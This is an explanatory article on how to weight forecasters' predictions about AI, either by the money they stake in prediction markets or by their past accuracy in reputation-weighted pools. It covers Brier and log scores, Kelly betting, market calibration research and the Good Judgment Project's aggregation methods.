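# Weighting Forecasters by Track Record or by Stake on Questions About AI

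## What does it mean to weight forecasters, and why are AI questions a hard case?

Forecast aggregation combines several people's predictions about an event into one. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton showed that the plain average of a crowd's guesses was closer to the truth than the individual guesses were. In 1961 Stone recast the average as an opinion pool, a formula in which some people's predictions can count for more than others'. Weighting forecasters means choosing how much each person's prediction counts. McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregating predictions from experts*, found no accepted theory for choosing these weights, so researchers judge a weighting rule by the accuracy of its combined forecasts.

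Forecasters can be weighted in three main ways. A prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, weights them by the money they stake. A reputation-weighted pool weights them by past accuracy. Cooke's method, which the risk analyst Roger Cooke developed around 1990, weights them by their performance on test questions that the person running the exercise can already answer. All three depend on someone finding out who was right, but for many questions about AI, people find out late, disagree about the answer, or never find out.

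### Scoring a forecast

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen, such as 80% that a model will pass some test by December. It can be scored only after resolution, when someone settles the question as true, false or a number. A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because events that a careful forecaster puts at 80% should still fail to happen about one time in five. Scores become informative when averaged over many questions.

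The Brier score (1950) is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. (Brier's original formula adds the squared gaps for both outcomes, which doubles these numbers.) The logarithmic score (1952) is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The same 80% forecast scores −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if the event happens and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if it doesn't.

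Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. For example, if a forecaster believes an event is 80% likely, reporting 80% gives an expected Brier score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, while reporting 90% gives 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17, which is worse. There are infinitely many proper rules, but these two are by far the most common in practice, according to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021).

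This property is easy to lose by accident. From 2011, the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a forecasting tournament that scored people by the Brier rule and showed the top 20 on leaderboards. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) warns that a contest for rank can remove the incentive to be truthful, because someone who only wants to reach the top 20 may do better by gambling on extreme probabilities. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that one version of the Brier score, weighted by how much a forecaster participates, also rewards exaggeration. Under a corrected version, honest forecasts scored 0.154 on average and exaggerated ones 0.160, where lower is better.

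Brier and logarithmic scores can differ sharply on rare events, and some of the AI questions people worry about most are about rare events. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. One forecaster says 2% every year and another says 0%. Until the catastrophe happens, the second has the better record. Suppose it happens in year fifty, after 49 quiet years. The Brier totals are then nearly equal, at 0.98 for the first forecaster and 1.00 for the second, while the logarithmic totals are 4.9 and infinity. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) lists that infinite penalty as a drawback in a training tool. For catastrophes it looks more like an advantage, although it comes too late to help anyone who relied on the second forecaster before then.

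### Combining three forecasts

Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cal forecast the same AI event. Ann says 80%, Ben 50% and Cal 20%. The two most widely used ways to combine them, according to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), are the linear and the logarithmic pool. A linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities:

$$p = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + w_3 p_3$$

where the weights add up to 1. A logarithmic pool takes a weighted geometric mean instead, and for a yes-or-no question the easiest way to compute it is in odds:

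$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}\right)^{w_1}\left(\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}\right)^{w_2}\left(\frac{p_3}{1-p_3}\right)^{w_3}$$

Ann's odds are 4 to 1, Ben's 1 to 1 and Cal's 1 to 4. With equal weights either pool gives 50%.

Weights can follow money. If Ann stakes $700, Ben $200 and Cal $100, their weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. (A real market's price comes from trading and only roughly matches this weighted average.) Weights can also follow track record, meaning scores on questions that have already resolved. One simple rule makes each weight proportional to one divided by the forecaster's average Brier score. If those scores are 0.24 for Ann, 0.08 for Ben and 0.04 for Cal, the weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

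| Basis of the weights | Ann (80%) | Ben (50%) | Cal (20%) | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| Stake | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 68% | 70% |
| Track record | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 35% | 33% |

The same three opinions make the event likely or unlikely depending on how the forecasters are weighted. Here, the choice between the linear and logarithmic pools changes the answer by only two percentage points, but it matters much more when someone is nearly certain. If Cal said 0.1% instead of 20%, the equal-weight linear pool would give 43% and the logarithmic pool 14%. If Cal said 0%, the logarithmic pool would give 0% whatever Ann and Ben thought. Forecasts of AI catastrophe can easily differ by that much. The choice of pool is also mathematically tied to the choice of score. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*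 matches each proper scoring rule to a pooling method, pairing the Brier score with the linear pool and the logarithmic score with the logarithmic pool.

Many pools finish by extremizing, which pushes the combined probability away from 50%. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* gives the example of raising 70% to 85%. Squaring the odds has nearly that effect, since 7 to 3 becomes 49 to 9, or 84%.

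Extremizing, or moving the average forecast further from 50%, can be justified when forecasters know different things. Suppose three people start from even odds and each sees one clue that alone would justify 70%. If the clues are independent, someone who had all three should multiply the odds, (7/3)³ ≈ 12.7, and forecast 93%. If all three people saw the same clue, the right forecast is still 70%. The average is 70% in both cases. *Combining Probability Forecasts* also explains extremizing by differences in what forecasters know. McAndrew and colleagues cite a related theorem: when forecasters are calibrated, so that events they put at 70% happen about 70% of the time, a linear pool of their forecasts is too spread out and needs correcting.

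How hard to push the pooled forecast therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, which nobody observes directly. People who forecast AI tend to look at the same public benchmark charts, which is a reason to push less. Pushing can also move the pooled forecast past every individual forecast. For example, squaring the odds of the stake-weighted logarithmic pool turns 70% into 84%, which is higher than Ann's forecast.

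### What each kind of weight assumes

Weighting by stake assumes that people who put down more money know more. Ann's $700 might come from knowing something about a training run, or from a large salary and a taste for gambling. Weighting by stake also assumes that forecasters will care about the payout when it comes.

Weighting by track record assumes that Cal's good scores reflect skill and not luck, and that the skill carries over to the new question. *Hurdles of using forecasting* gives a reason to doubt the second assumption. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is a good habit for forecasting the next few months but may be a bad one for forecasting the next ten years.

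Cooke's method weights experts without waiting for a track record. The analyst asks them seed questions, which are in their own field and have answers the analyst knows or will soon know, and computes weights from the results. The method assumes instead that an expert who does well on the seed questions will also do well on the question that matters.

Equal weighting, too, assumes that no available measure separates good forecasters from bad ones reliably enough to be worth using. This assumption has some support. McAndrew and colleagues report that more advanced methods have improved only marginally on the plain average, so that average is the benchmark for any weighting scheme.

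### Four kinds of AI question

Some AI questions resolve within months. In June 2026 Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, was asking forecasters to predict the highest score on August 31 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of AI models' capabilities. By October, 755 Metaculus forecasters had put the best score before 2027 on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, at 96.5. Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025) opened in July of that year and closed in November. People also bet money on such questions. The Information reported nearly $10 million in bets on the latest OpenAI model in a single week.

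Even a question about a benchmark needs careful wording. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when the organisation behind the ARC benchmarks tested it with the standard software, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. A question that didn't specify the software would have had two defensible answers.

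Other questions have fairly clear criteria but take years to resolve. The best-known are about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of what people can, will arrive, or whether it will arrive by 2030. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the criteria of a Metaculus question, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to expose the machine. In October 2026 the median date on Metaculus was November 2030, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. Four months earlier the median had been February 2033. A companion question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), is scheduled to resolve on January 1, 2200.

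Deadlines also affect the two sides differently. A forecast of AGI by 2030 can come true on any day before then, while a sceptic can be proved right only after the deadline passes. Until one of these happens, neither can be scored. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, conclude that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check anyone's calibration.

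Other questions can be settled only by a disputed judgement, such as whether an existing system "is" AGI. That dispute intensified over GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that it was reasonable to feel "we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as Siegler (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. A month later, the Metaculus questions on general AI, which do have written criteria, were still open.

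Markets deal with this in different ways. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a market offered through a cryptocurrency wallet, pays if OpenAI announces by the end of 2029 that it has attained AGI. The outcome therefore depends on what OpenAI announces rather than on what its system can do, and Brockman's remarks show that an announcement can also be ambiguous. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* has stricter rules, under which "AGI-level" and "near-AGI" do not count. On one of its own AGI markets, Manifold has its moderators judge any possible yes, and they promise to "dig into the nitty gritty".

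The choice of judge then determines who looks skilled. If Ann's 80% had been a forecast of AGI by the end of September 2026, it would score 0.04 with Huang as the judge and 0.64 under the Metaculus criteria. A pool that learned from the result would raise Ann's weight in the first case and cut it in the second. Definitions alone can also change forecasts by decades. In the survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

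The last kind never resolves in a way that anyone can observe or collect on. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters put a 1% chance on humans being extinct five years after AGI. If humans are extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, so scores can exist only if the question resolves "no". The lowest forecast then gets the best score. A 1% forecast earns a Brier score of 0.0001 and a 20% forecast earns 0.04, and no later catastrophe can correct the ranking. Very good outcomes cause a milder version of this problem. *Hurdles of using forecasting* observes that a bet on "unimaginable wealth" pays the winner in money that has by then lost much of its value.

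Counterfactual questions are worse, because nobody can observe the answer. Suppose a forecast of high risk leads governments to act, and the disaster never comes. We can't tell whether the forecast was wrong or the action worked, because that depends on what would have happened if governments had done nothing. One could ask for the probability of disaster if nobody takes any measures, but that question can't be resolved once somebody does. This is a loss, since Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasts become useful to decision-makers when they show how outcomes change under different choices.

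Every weighting method relies on resolved questions to identify good forecasters. A market moves money from people who were wrong to people who were right only at payout, or earlier if prices move and traders sell. A reputation-weighted pool cannot update anyone's record until a question resolves. Cooke's method scores experts on seed questions with known answers, but not on the target question. In practice, evidence about who forecasts AI well comes almost entirely from questions that resolve within months, and these are seldom the ones people argue about. *Mantic Monday*, Astral Codex Ten's column on prediction markets, suggests that the big exchanges may not have the right questions. Its examples of questions that important disagreements depend on are whether scaling will get all the way to AGI and whether AI will be misaligned.

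## How does a market give weight to the money staked?

The standard prediction market contract is binary, paying $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who pays 62 cents for a contract on "an AI system passes this test by December" gains 38 cents if that happens and loses the 62 cents otherwise, so buying is profitable on average if the true chance is above 62%. The two leading exchanges are Kalshi, which US regulators oversee, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain and lets people trade under pseudonyms. Lux and Sapozhnikov (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Crowds*, put trading on prediction markets at nearly $64 billion in 2025 and on course for $325 billion in 2026.

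Traders set the price by making and accepting offers. Makers post standing offers, such as an offer to buy 500 contracts at 61 cents, and takers accept the best one available. When a taker buys YES at 62 cents, the person on the other side in effect pays 38 cents for a NO contract, which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. Together they put up the dollar that one of them will collect. A trader who thinks 62 cents is too low can keep buying. Each purchase uses up the cheapest offers, so the price climbs until the trader thinks it is fair or runs out of money. A trader with more money can therefore move the price further than someone with the same opinion and less money.

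A bettor's weight in the market depends on how much of their money they will risk. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) assume that everyone follows the Kelly betting rule, which allows the weights to be calculated exactly.

### If everyone bets by the Kelly rule

A trader who stakes everything on each favourable bet maximizes their average profit but will almost certainly go broke eventually. Staking a small fixed sum avoids ruin but gives up the chance to reinvest winnings. Kelly betting lies between the two. The trader stakes the fraction of their wealth that maximizes the expected logarithm of their wealth after the bet, which makes wealth grow fastest over a long run of bets.

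Call the price m, the trader's own probability p, and the fraction of wealth staked on YES f. If the event happens, each dollar of wealth becomes 1 − f + f/m, because the stake buys f/m contracts. If it doesn't, each dollar becomes 1 − f. The trader therefore chooses f to maximize

$$p \ln\left(1 - f + \frac{f}{m}\right) + (1-p)\ln(1-f)$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$f = \frac{p-m}{1-m}$$

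A trader whose probability is below the price bets on NO, and the same calculation gives a stake of (m − p)/m. A trader whose probability equals the price doesn't bet.

The next step is to find the price at which the bets balance. Let trader i have a share w_i of all the money in the market. Dividing each stake by the cost of a contract shows that a trader above the price buys w_i(p_i − m)/(m(1 − m)) YES contracts, and a trader below it buys w_i(m − p_i)/(m(1 − m)) NO contracts. Every YES contract needs a NO contract on the other side, so the two totals must be equal. The denominators cancel, which leaves

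$$\sum_{p_i > m} w_i (p_i - m) = \sum_{p_i < m} w_i (m - p_i)$$

Collecting terms, and remembering that the shares add up to 1, gives

$$m = \sum_i w_i p_i$$

The price is the average of everyone's probabilities, weighted by their shares of the total wealth. If Ann, Ben and Cal give probabilities of 80%, 50% and 20% and have $700, $200 and $100, the price is 68 cents.

Now suppose each of them has $100 and the price is 50 cents. Ann stakes (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 60% of her money on YES, Cal stakes 60% on NO, and Ben doesn't bet. Ann's $60 buys 120 contracts, so if the event happens, she ends with $160, Ben still has $100, and Cal has $40.

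Substituting the Kelly stake into the formulas for wealth shows that a YES multiplies a trader's wealth by p/m and a NO multiplies it by (1 − p)/(1 − m). In both cases, the multiplier is the probability the trader gave to what happened, divided by its price. For Ann, this is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6.

| | Ann's share | Ben's share | Cal's share | Price of the next contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
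| After one YES | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| After a second YES | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| After a YES and then a NO | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

The table assumes that the next contract is on a similar event and that nobody changes their mind. The price goes from 50 to 62 cents only because Ann has more money to bet with. In the last row the price is back at 50 cents, but Ben is now the richest of the three, which is reasonable, since a 50% forecaster would expect one YES and one NO.

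This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Each trader's share of wealth serves as the probability, before the event, that the trader's forecasts are the right ones. Bayes' rule multiplies that share by the probability the trader gave to what happened, then divides by the average of those probabilities across all traders, weighted by wealth. That average is the price, so the payouts update the shares without anyone having to apply Bayes' rule.

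Beygelzimer and colleagues checked this in a simulation of 100 Kelly bettors with equal starting wealth and fixed, random beliefs. After 15 rounds in which the event happened 10 times, the bettors who put its chance at about two-thirds were the richest, and the distribution of wealth across the group matched the Bayesian answer almost perfectly.

### How far the price can fall behind the best trader

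The same multiplication yields a guarantee. Let L be the market's total logarithmic score over a series of questions, treating each price as a forecast, and let L_i be trader i's total. Lower is better. Multiplying the factors together, trader i ends with a share of w_i × e^(L − L_i), where w_i is the starting share. Nobody can own more than all the money, so that share is at most 1, and rearranging gives

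$$L \le L_i + \ln\frac{1}{w_i}$$

The market's total loss exceeds any trader's by at most the natural logarithm of one over that trader's initial share. With three equal traders, the limit is ln 3 = 1.10. After two YES outcomes, the market's total loss is 1.17 and Ann's is 0.45, a gap of 0.72. The limit holds for every sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary picks to make the market predict badly.

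This guarantee is relative to the traders who take part, so if all of them are badly wrong, the price can be badly wrong too. It is also weak unless there are many questions. With 1,000 equal traders, the limit is 6.9 in total. That is a negligible 0.007 per question over 1,000 questions, but 0.69 per question over ten, which is as much as a forecaster loses by saying 50% every time. Ten would be a large number of resolved questions about when AGI will arrive.

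### When a stake is a track record, and when it isn't

The formula for a trader's share also shows that weighting by stake is equivalent to weighting by track record if all traders start with the same amount of money, money enters and leaves each account only through bets, and questions keep resolving. Under these conditions, the ratio between two traders' weights depends only on their scores, and any money a trader has gained came from earlier forecasts that beat the price.

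Money brought in from outside the market gives a trader weight without any record of forecasting. A newcomer with ten times the average trader's wealth gets the same weight as someone who has earned a lead of ln 10 = 2.3 in total log score. Earning that lead by forecasting would take about five results in a row like Ann's first one, each an 80% forecast that came true when the price was 50 cents.

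Deposits on real exchanges are very unequal. In a set of Polymarket contracts on a video-game tournament, the top 10% of accounts supplied 97.8% of the $181.93 million deposited, according to Finance Magnates' *Being Right About Dota 2 Paid Less Than Trading the Odds*. Most traders are also new. Active Polymarket accounts grew from about 1,600 in December 2023 to more than 519,000 two years later, according to The Jerusalem Post, so few can have had time to build a long record. The money that newcomers bring in also keeps wealth from settling on the best forecasters the way it does in the simulation.

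Outside money may still be some evidence of knowledge. Siemroth argues that people with more to invest can profit more from finding out the answer, so the largest traders should also be the best informed. That is plausible for a fund that can pay analysts, but less plausible for a question like whether AI will be misaligned, where nobody knows what research would settle the answer.

Traders also differ in how much risk they will take. Many serious bettors use fractional Kelly, staking only a fraction λ of what the Kelly rule recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that the price is then a weighted average of their forecasts, with each trader's weight equal to wealth times λ. If Ann, Ben and Cal have equal wealth but Cal stakes only half the Kelly amount, the price becomes (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1)/2.5 = 0.56.

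Betting half as much is mathematically the same as betting the full amount on a probability halfway between one's own and the price. The smaller weight is right for a trader who suspects that other people know something, but a trader who bets less because they need the money for rent gets the same smaller weight. Fractional betting also slows the transfer of wealth to good forecasters. In a simulation with λ = 0.2, the price kept fluctuating and followed recent outcomes much more than old ones. Discounting each result by 4% per round fit the price best, so a result 17 rounds old counted about half as much as the latest.

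When traders hedge, their stakes no longer reflect their beliefs. Suppose a translator thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and would halve their wealth. If they maximize the logarithm of wealth, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to them with AGI as without it. They would therefore buy a YES contract at any price up to 33 cents, which can push the market price above their own 20% estimate. So far, prediction markets have been too thin for much hedging.

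Betting for fun or out of loyalty is much more common. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) analysed anonymized trades from Kalshi's 2024 election markets. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris and had the worst returns of any group. People with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to the politics of the area where they lived. Crane and Strumpf take this as support for the marginal-trader hypothesis, which holds that a small group of active, unbiased traders sets the price and wins money from everyone else.

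This works only if the active traders are allowed to bet enough. PredictIt, an exchange that limited each trader to $850 per contract, had a worse Brier score on the presidential race (0.219) than four markets without such a cap (0.166 to 0.185). These scores all rest on one outcome, so the gap is weak evidence by itself. The races for the House of Representatives provide similar evidence. Kalshi's 24 district contracts drew less than $250,000 in total and scored 0.241, worse than the 0.192 of a poll-based model from the website FiveThirtyEight.

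Prices in thin markets are also easy to move. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) describes an experiment on Manifold, which uses play money, where randomly placed trades moved prices for weeks. The effect was largest in markets with few traders.

### Manski's objection

In 2006 the economist Charles Manski objected to reading prices as average beliefs at all. He considered traders who care only about average profit and have limited budgets, rather than Kelly bettors. Such a trader stakes the whole budget on YES if their probability is above the price, and on NO if it is below. Suppose budgets are equal and the price is 70 cents. A dollar buys 1/0.7 YES contracts or 1/0.3 NO contracts, so the two sides balance only if 70% of the traders bet on YES.

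In this model, a price of 70 cents is compatible with any average belief between about 49% and about 91%. The average is about 49% if the 70% each think the chance is barely above 70% and the other 30% think it is zero. It is about 91% if the 70% are certain and the other 30% think the chance is just under 70%. The price is closer to a vote than to an average, since it would not change if Ann raised her forecast from 80% to 99%.

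Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied, also in 2006, that the result depends on an extreme assumption about betting. Nearly everyone keeps some money back, and people whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth produce a price equal to the wealth-weighted average belief, as in the Kelly result. Under other assumptions about risk, they found that the price usually stays close to the average belief, though the gap tends to grow when opinions are far apart or the price is near 0 or 1. In later work, Gomez Cram, Guo and colleagues derive conditions under which prices of contracts on company earnings equal subjective probabilities.

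The reply is convincing for a typical contract, where traders disagree by a few points and risk a small part of their wealth. It is less convincing for AI, where one person may put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 20%. Both sides of the dispute are also discussing the traders' average belief, whether weighted by money or counted by budget. A forecaster who wants the probability of the event still has to ask whether the traders with the money are well informed.

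### Do skilled traders hold the money?

Roberto Gomez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung tested this in *Prediction Market Accuracy* (2026). They examined $13.76 billion of trades that 1.72 million Polymarket accounts made from 2023 to 2025 on 98,906 events.

Profit alone is a poor measure of skill, because some people win by luck. The four economists re-ran each account's actual trades 10,000 times, choosing their direction at random for each event, and compared the account's real profit with the simulated profits. They classed 3.14% of accounts as skilled winners. Only 12% of the accounts with the largest profits beat the simulations. About 60% of the accounts they classed as lucky winners lost money on a separate set of events.

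With 1.72 million accounts, some would pass any such test by chance, so the check on separate events matters most. In that check, 44% of the skilled accounts qualified as skilled again. If their earlier results had been only luck, the figure should have been close to 3%, the rate for all accounts. In a parallel test of professionally managed mutual funds, about 10% of the skilled funds stayed skilled. But more than half of the skilled accounts did not qualify a second time, so even this careful label is unreliable for any one trader.

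Stakes follow skill only in part. According to LeCompte's summary in *Wisdom of a Few?*, skilled traders and market makers (firms or people who continuously offer to buy and sell) together took over 30% of the profits while making up about 3.2% of accounts. So winnings do flow towards skill, as the Kelly model predicts. But according to Gomez-Cram in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, the unskilled majority still supplies most of the trading volume and contributes nothing to accuracy. The skilled minority is first to react to news, its trades predict both later prices and final outcomes, and prices are closer to the truth when it accounts for more of the trading. Weighting each opinion by the dollars behind it would mostly count the majority's opinions. The market price is more accurate than that because the skilled minority trades against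 the majority's mistakes.

Profit can be a poor measure of forecasting skill. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* describes an analysis of 222 million trades that separates how much of each trader's return came from picking the right side and how much came from getting a good price. Ordinary traders who picked the winner more than half the time still lost money, while automated traders who were right about half the time made nine-figure profits.

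Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, explain how such profits arise on Kalshi. In markets about a single company or person, which would include most contracts on OpenAI or Anthropic, takers pay too much for YES at every price level. Makers sell to them and hold the position until the event resolves. They gain 16.34 cents on the 63.4% of contracts they win and lose 23.13 cents on the rest, for an average profit of 1.91 cents per contract. A maker can earn this without any view on the event. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made $70,000 on Polymarket in a similar way, by betting $440,000 against unlikely events.

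The randomization test is less exposed to this objection than raw profit is, because it varies the side of each trade. But someone who always bets against hype would pass it too. That habit is a useful skill on many contracts about AI, but it is different from knowing which lab will release what. There is also evidence for the other side. InGame reports on a study in which people who made money on Polymarket were better at picking winners, even though posting offers instead of accepting them cut the risk of a loss by nearly 36 percentage points.

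The size of a single bet is a weak predictor of whether it is correct. In *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), large trades that came first in a price move were on the right side 52.3% of the time, against a baseline of 50.2%. Runs of three or more large trades in the same direction did no better than the baseline.

The test is also limited because the researchers saw accounts, not people. A profitable trade may be a hedge, or one leg of a strategy that loses money overall, as *From Iran to Taylor Swift* points out. Some winners may also be insiders, whom the researchers flagged separately with a rule of thumb. The 3.14% come from markets on politics, sport, cryptocurrency and everything else, so the label doesn't show what any of them is skilled at.

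### How well prices match what happens, by subject

Prices can be compared with outcomes, whatever they mean in theory. The broadest comparison is *The knowability of the future* by Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues, published in PNAS in October 2026. It covers about a million resolved contracts and questions on Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. Overall, events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, called this result unsurprising.

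However, forecasts were too high for military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for elections, according to Blizovsky (2026) on the Israeli science site Hayadan. Technology is the category closest to AI, so a price on an AI breakthrough is more likely to be too high than too low.

Decker (2026) argues in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* that calibration is the wrong standard. A market that gave every team in a sports league a 50% chance in every match would be perfectly calibrated but worthless. The Brier score rewards forecasts for moving away from the base rate in the right direction, so it is a better test of whether a market adds information.

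*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) looks more closely at where calibration fails, using 353 million trades on 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts up to the end of 2025. For each group of trades, Le fits a line relating the log-odds of the outcome to the log-odds of the price. A slope of 1 means prices match how often the outcomes occur. A slope above 1 means prices are too close to 50 cents, so favourites are too cheap and longshots too expensive. A slope below 1 means prices are too extreme.

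| Subject (Kalshi) | Last hour | 1 to 2 days ahead | 1 week to 1 month ahead | More than 1 month ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

Political prices are too close to 50 cents at almost every horizon, on both Polymarket and Kalshi. A political contract priced at 70 cents a week before it resolves corresponds to a chance of about 83%. Weather prices shortly before the event are too far from 50 cents. Across the finer groups that Le uses, the average slope rises from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month ahead. Roughly half of the raw variation between groups is estimation noise, so the general pattern is more reliable than the estimates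 for individual groups.

Trade size matters only in politics. On Kalshi, the slope there is 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100, so the prices of the larger trades were further from the truth. If a bigger stake were a sign of better information, those prices should have been closer. The result is fragile on Polymarket, though, and a trade counted as large can cost as little as five dollars.

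Le's six subjects don't include technology, and Le doesn't analyse the leftover category that contains Polymarket's contracts on technology launches. If the average slope for distant contracts held for AI, a breakthrough priced at 10 cents would have about a 5% chance of happening. Other work supports the direction of this correction. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, find that cheap contracts on Kalshi win far less often than buyers need to break even. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that experienced traders as well as beginners lose money on cheap Polymarket contracts. It mentions an explanation similar to Manski's, that the price of a longshot may reflect the beliefs of whoever is keenest to buy it.

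Many of the best-known AI contracts also combine two forecasts, one about whether something will happen and one about when. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) notes that studies of Polymarket profits and prices have not separated the two. A trader who is right that AGI is coming but expects it a year too early loses the whole stake. The payout then gives more money, and so more weight in later prices, to traders who may have thought AGI would never come.

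## How do reputation-weighted pools work, and do they beat markets?

A reputation-weighted pool needs no money. People enter probabilities, revise them as often as they like, and see their scores once the questions resolve. A formula combines their latest forecasts. Researchers call this way of collecting forecasts a prediction poll, to distinguish it from a prediction market.

Two reputation-weighted pools are well documented. The Good Judgment Project, a team of academics and volunteers based at the University of Pennsylvania, used one to win the IARPA tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2015 and had mostly geopolitical questions. Metaculus ran the other, called the Metaculus Prediction, until November 2024.

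### From track records to one probability

Raw Brier scores are a poor basis for weights because some questions are much easier than others. If the average forecaster scores 0.04 on an easy question and 0.30 on a hard one, then 0.06 on the easy question is worse than average, while 0.20 on the hard one is better. Raw averages also encourage people to avoid hard questions. A forecaster with an average of 0.10 who believes an event has a 30% chance expects to score 0.21 on it, which would worsen that average. Pools therefore compare each score with other people's scores on the same question. The Good Judgment Project subtracted the average score and divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread.

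Related questions need a further correction. Metaculus gives the example of asking whether each of 15 countries will confirm cases of a new strain of mpox. Most of the answers will be the same, depending on whether the virus spreads, so 15 good forecasts are weaker evidence of skill than 15 on unrelated subjects. For a 2024 tournament of forecasting bots, Metaculus proposed giving each of N related questions a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1). A group of three then counts as 1.5 questions, and a group of 64 as about six. AI questions often come in such groups, since one strong new model can settle several benchmark questions at once.

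The next step is to shrink scores based on few questions towards the average, because a few good results may be luck. A simple rule multiplies a forecaster's average relative score by n/(n + 20), where n is the number of resolved questions. Someone who beat the field by one standard deviation on five questions gets an adjusted score of 0.2. Someone who beat it by half a standard deviation on 80 questions gets 0.4 and ranks higher. The Good Judgment Project's leaderboards had a similar effect, because anyone who skipped a question received the average score on it. Metaculus started new users with a reputation just below average, and they had to earn a higher one.

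Pools also have to give old forecasts less weight, since a good forecaster's opinion from last spring may be worse than a mediocre forecaster's from this morning. According to *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024), the Good Judgment Project in its final season kept only the most recent 20% of ordinary forecasters' forecasts on each question. It kept the most recent 73% for superforecasters, the top 2% of forecasters from each earlier season.

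The weights rose steeply with accuracy. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that scores each forecaster from 0.1 for the worst record to 1 for the best, then raises the score to the fourth power. A forecaster halfway up the scale, at 0.55, gets a weight of 0.09, about an eleventh of the best forecaster's. In the final season, the most accurate person in the ordinary teams had about 16 times the weight of the median one. Smaller adjustments rewarded frequent updating, time spent on the site, and high scores on tests of intelligence and political knowledge.

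The last steps are to pool and extremize. The project took the weighted average p and computed

$$\hat p = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}$$

which raises the odds to the power a. For ordinary teams a was 1.5, which turns 70% into 78%. For superforecasters, who may already have shared more of what they knew, it was 1.32, which turns 70% into 75%. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that people still dispute whether to extremize at all.

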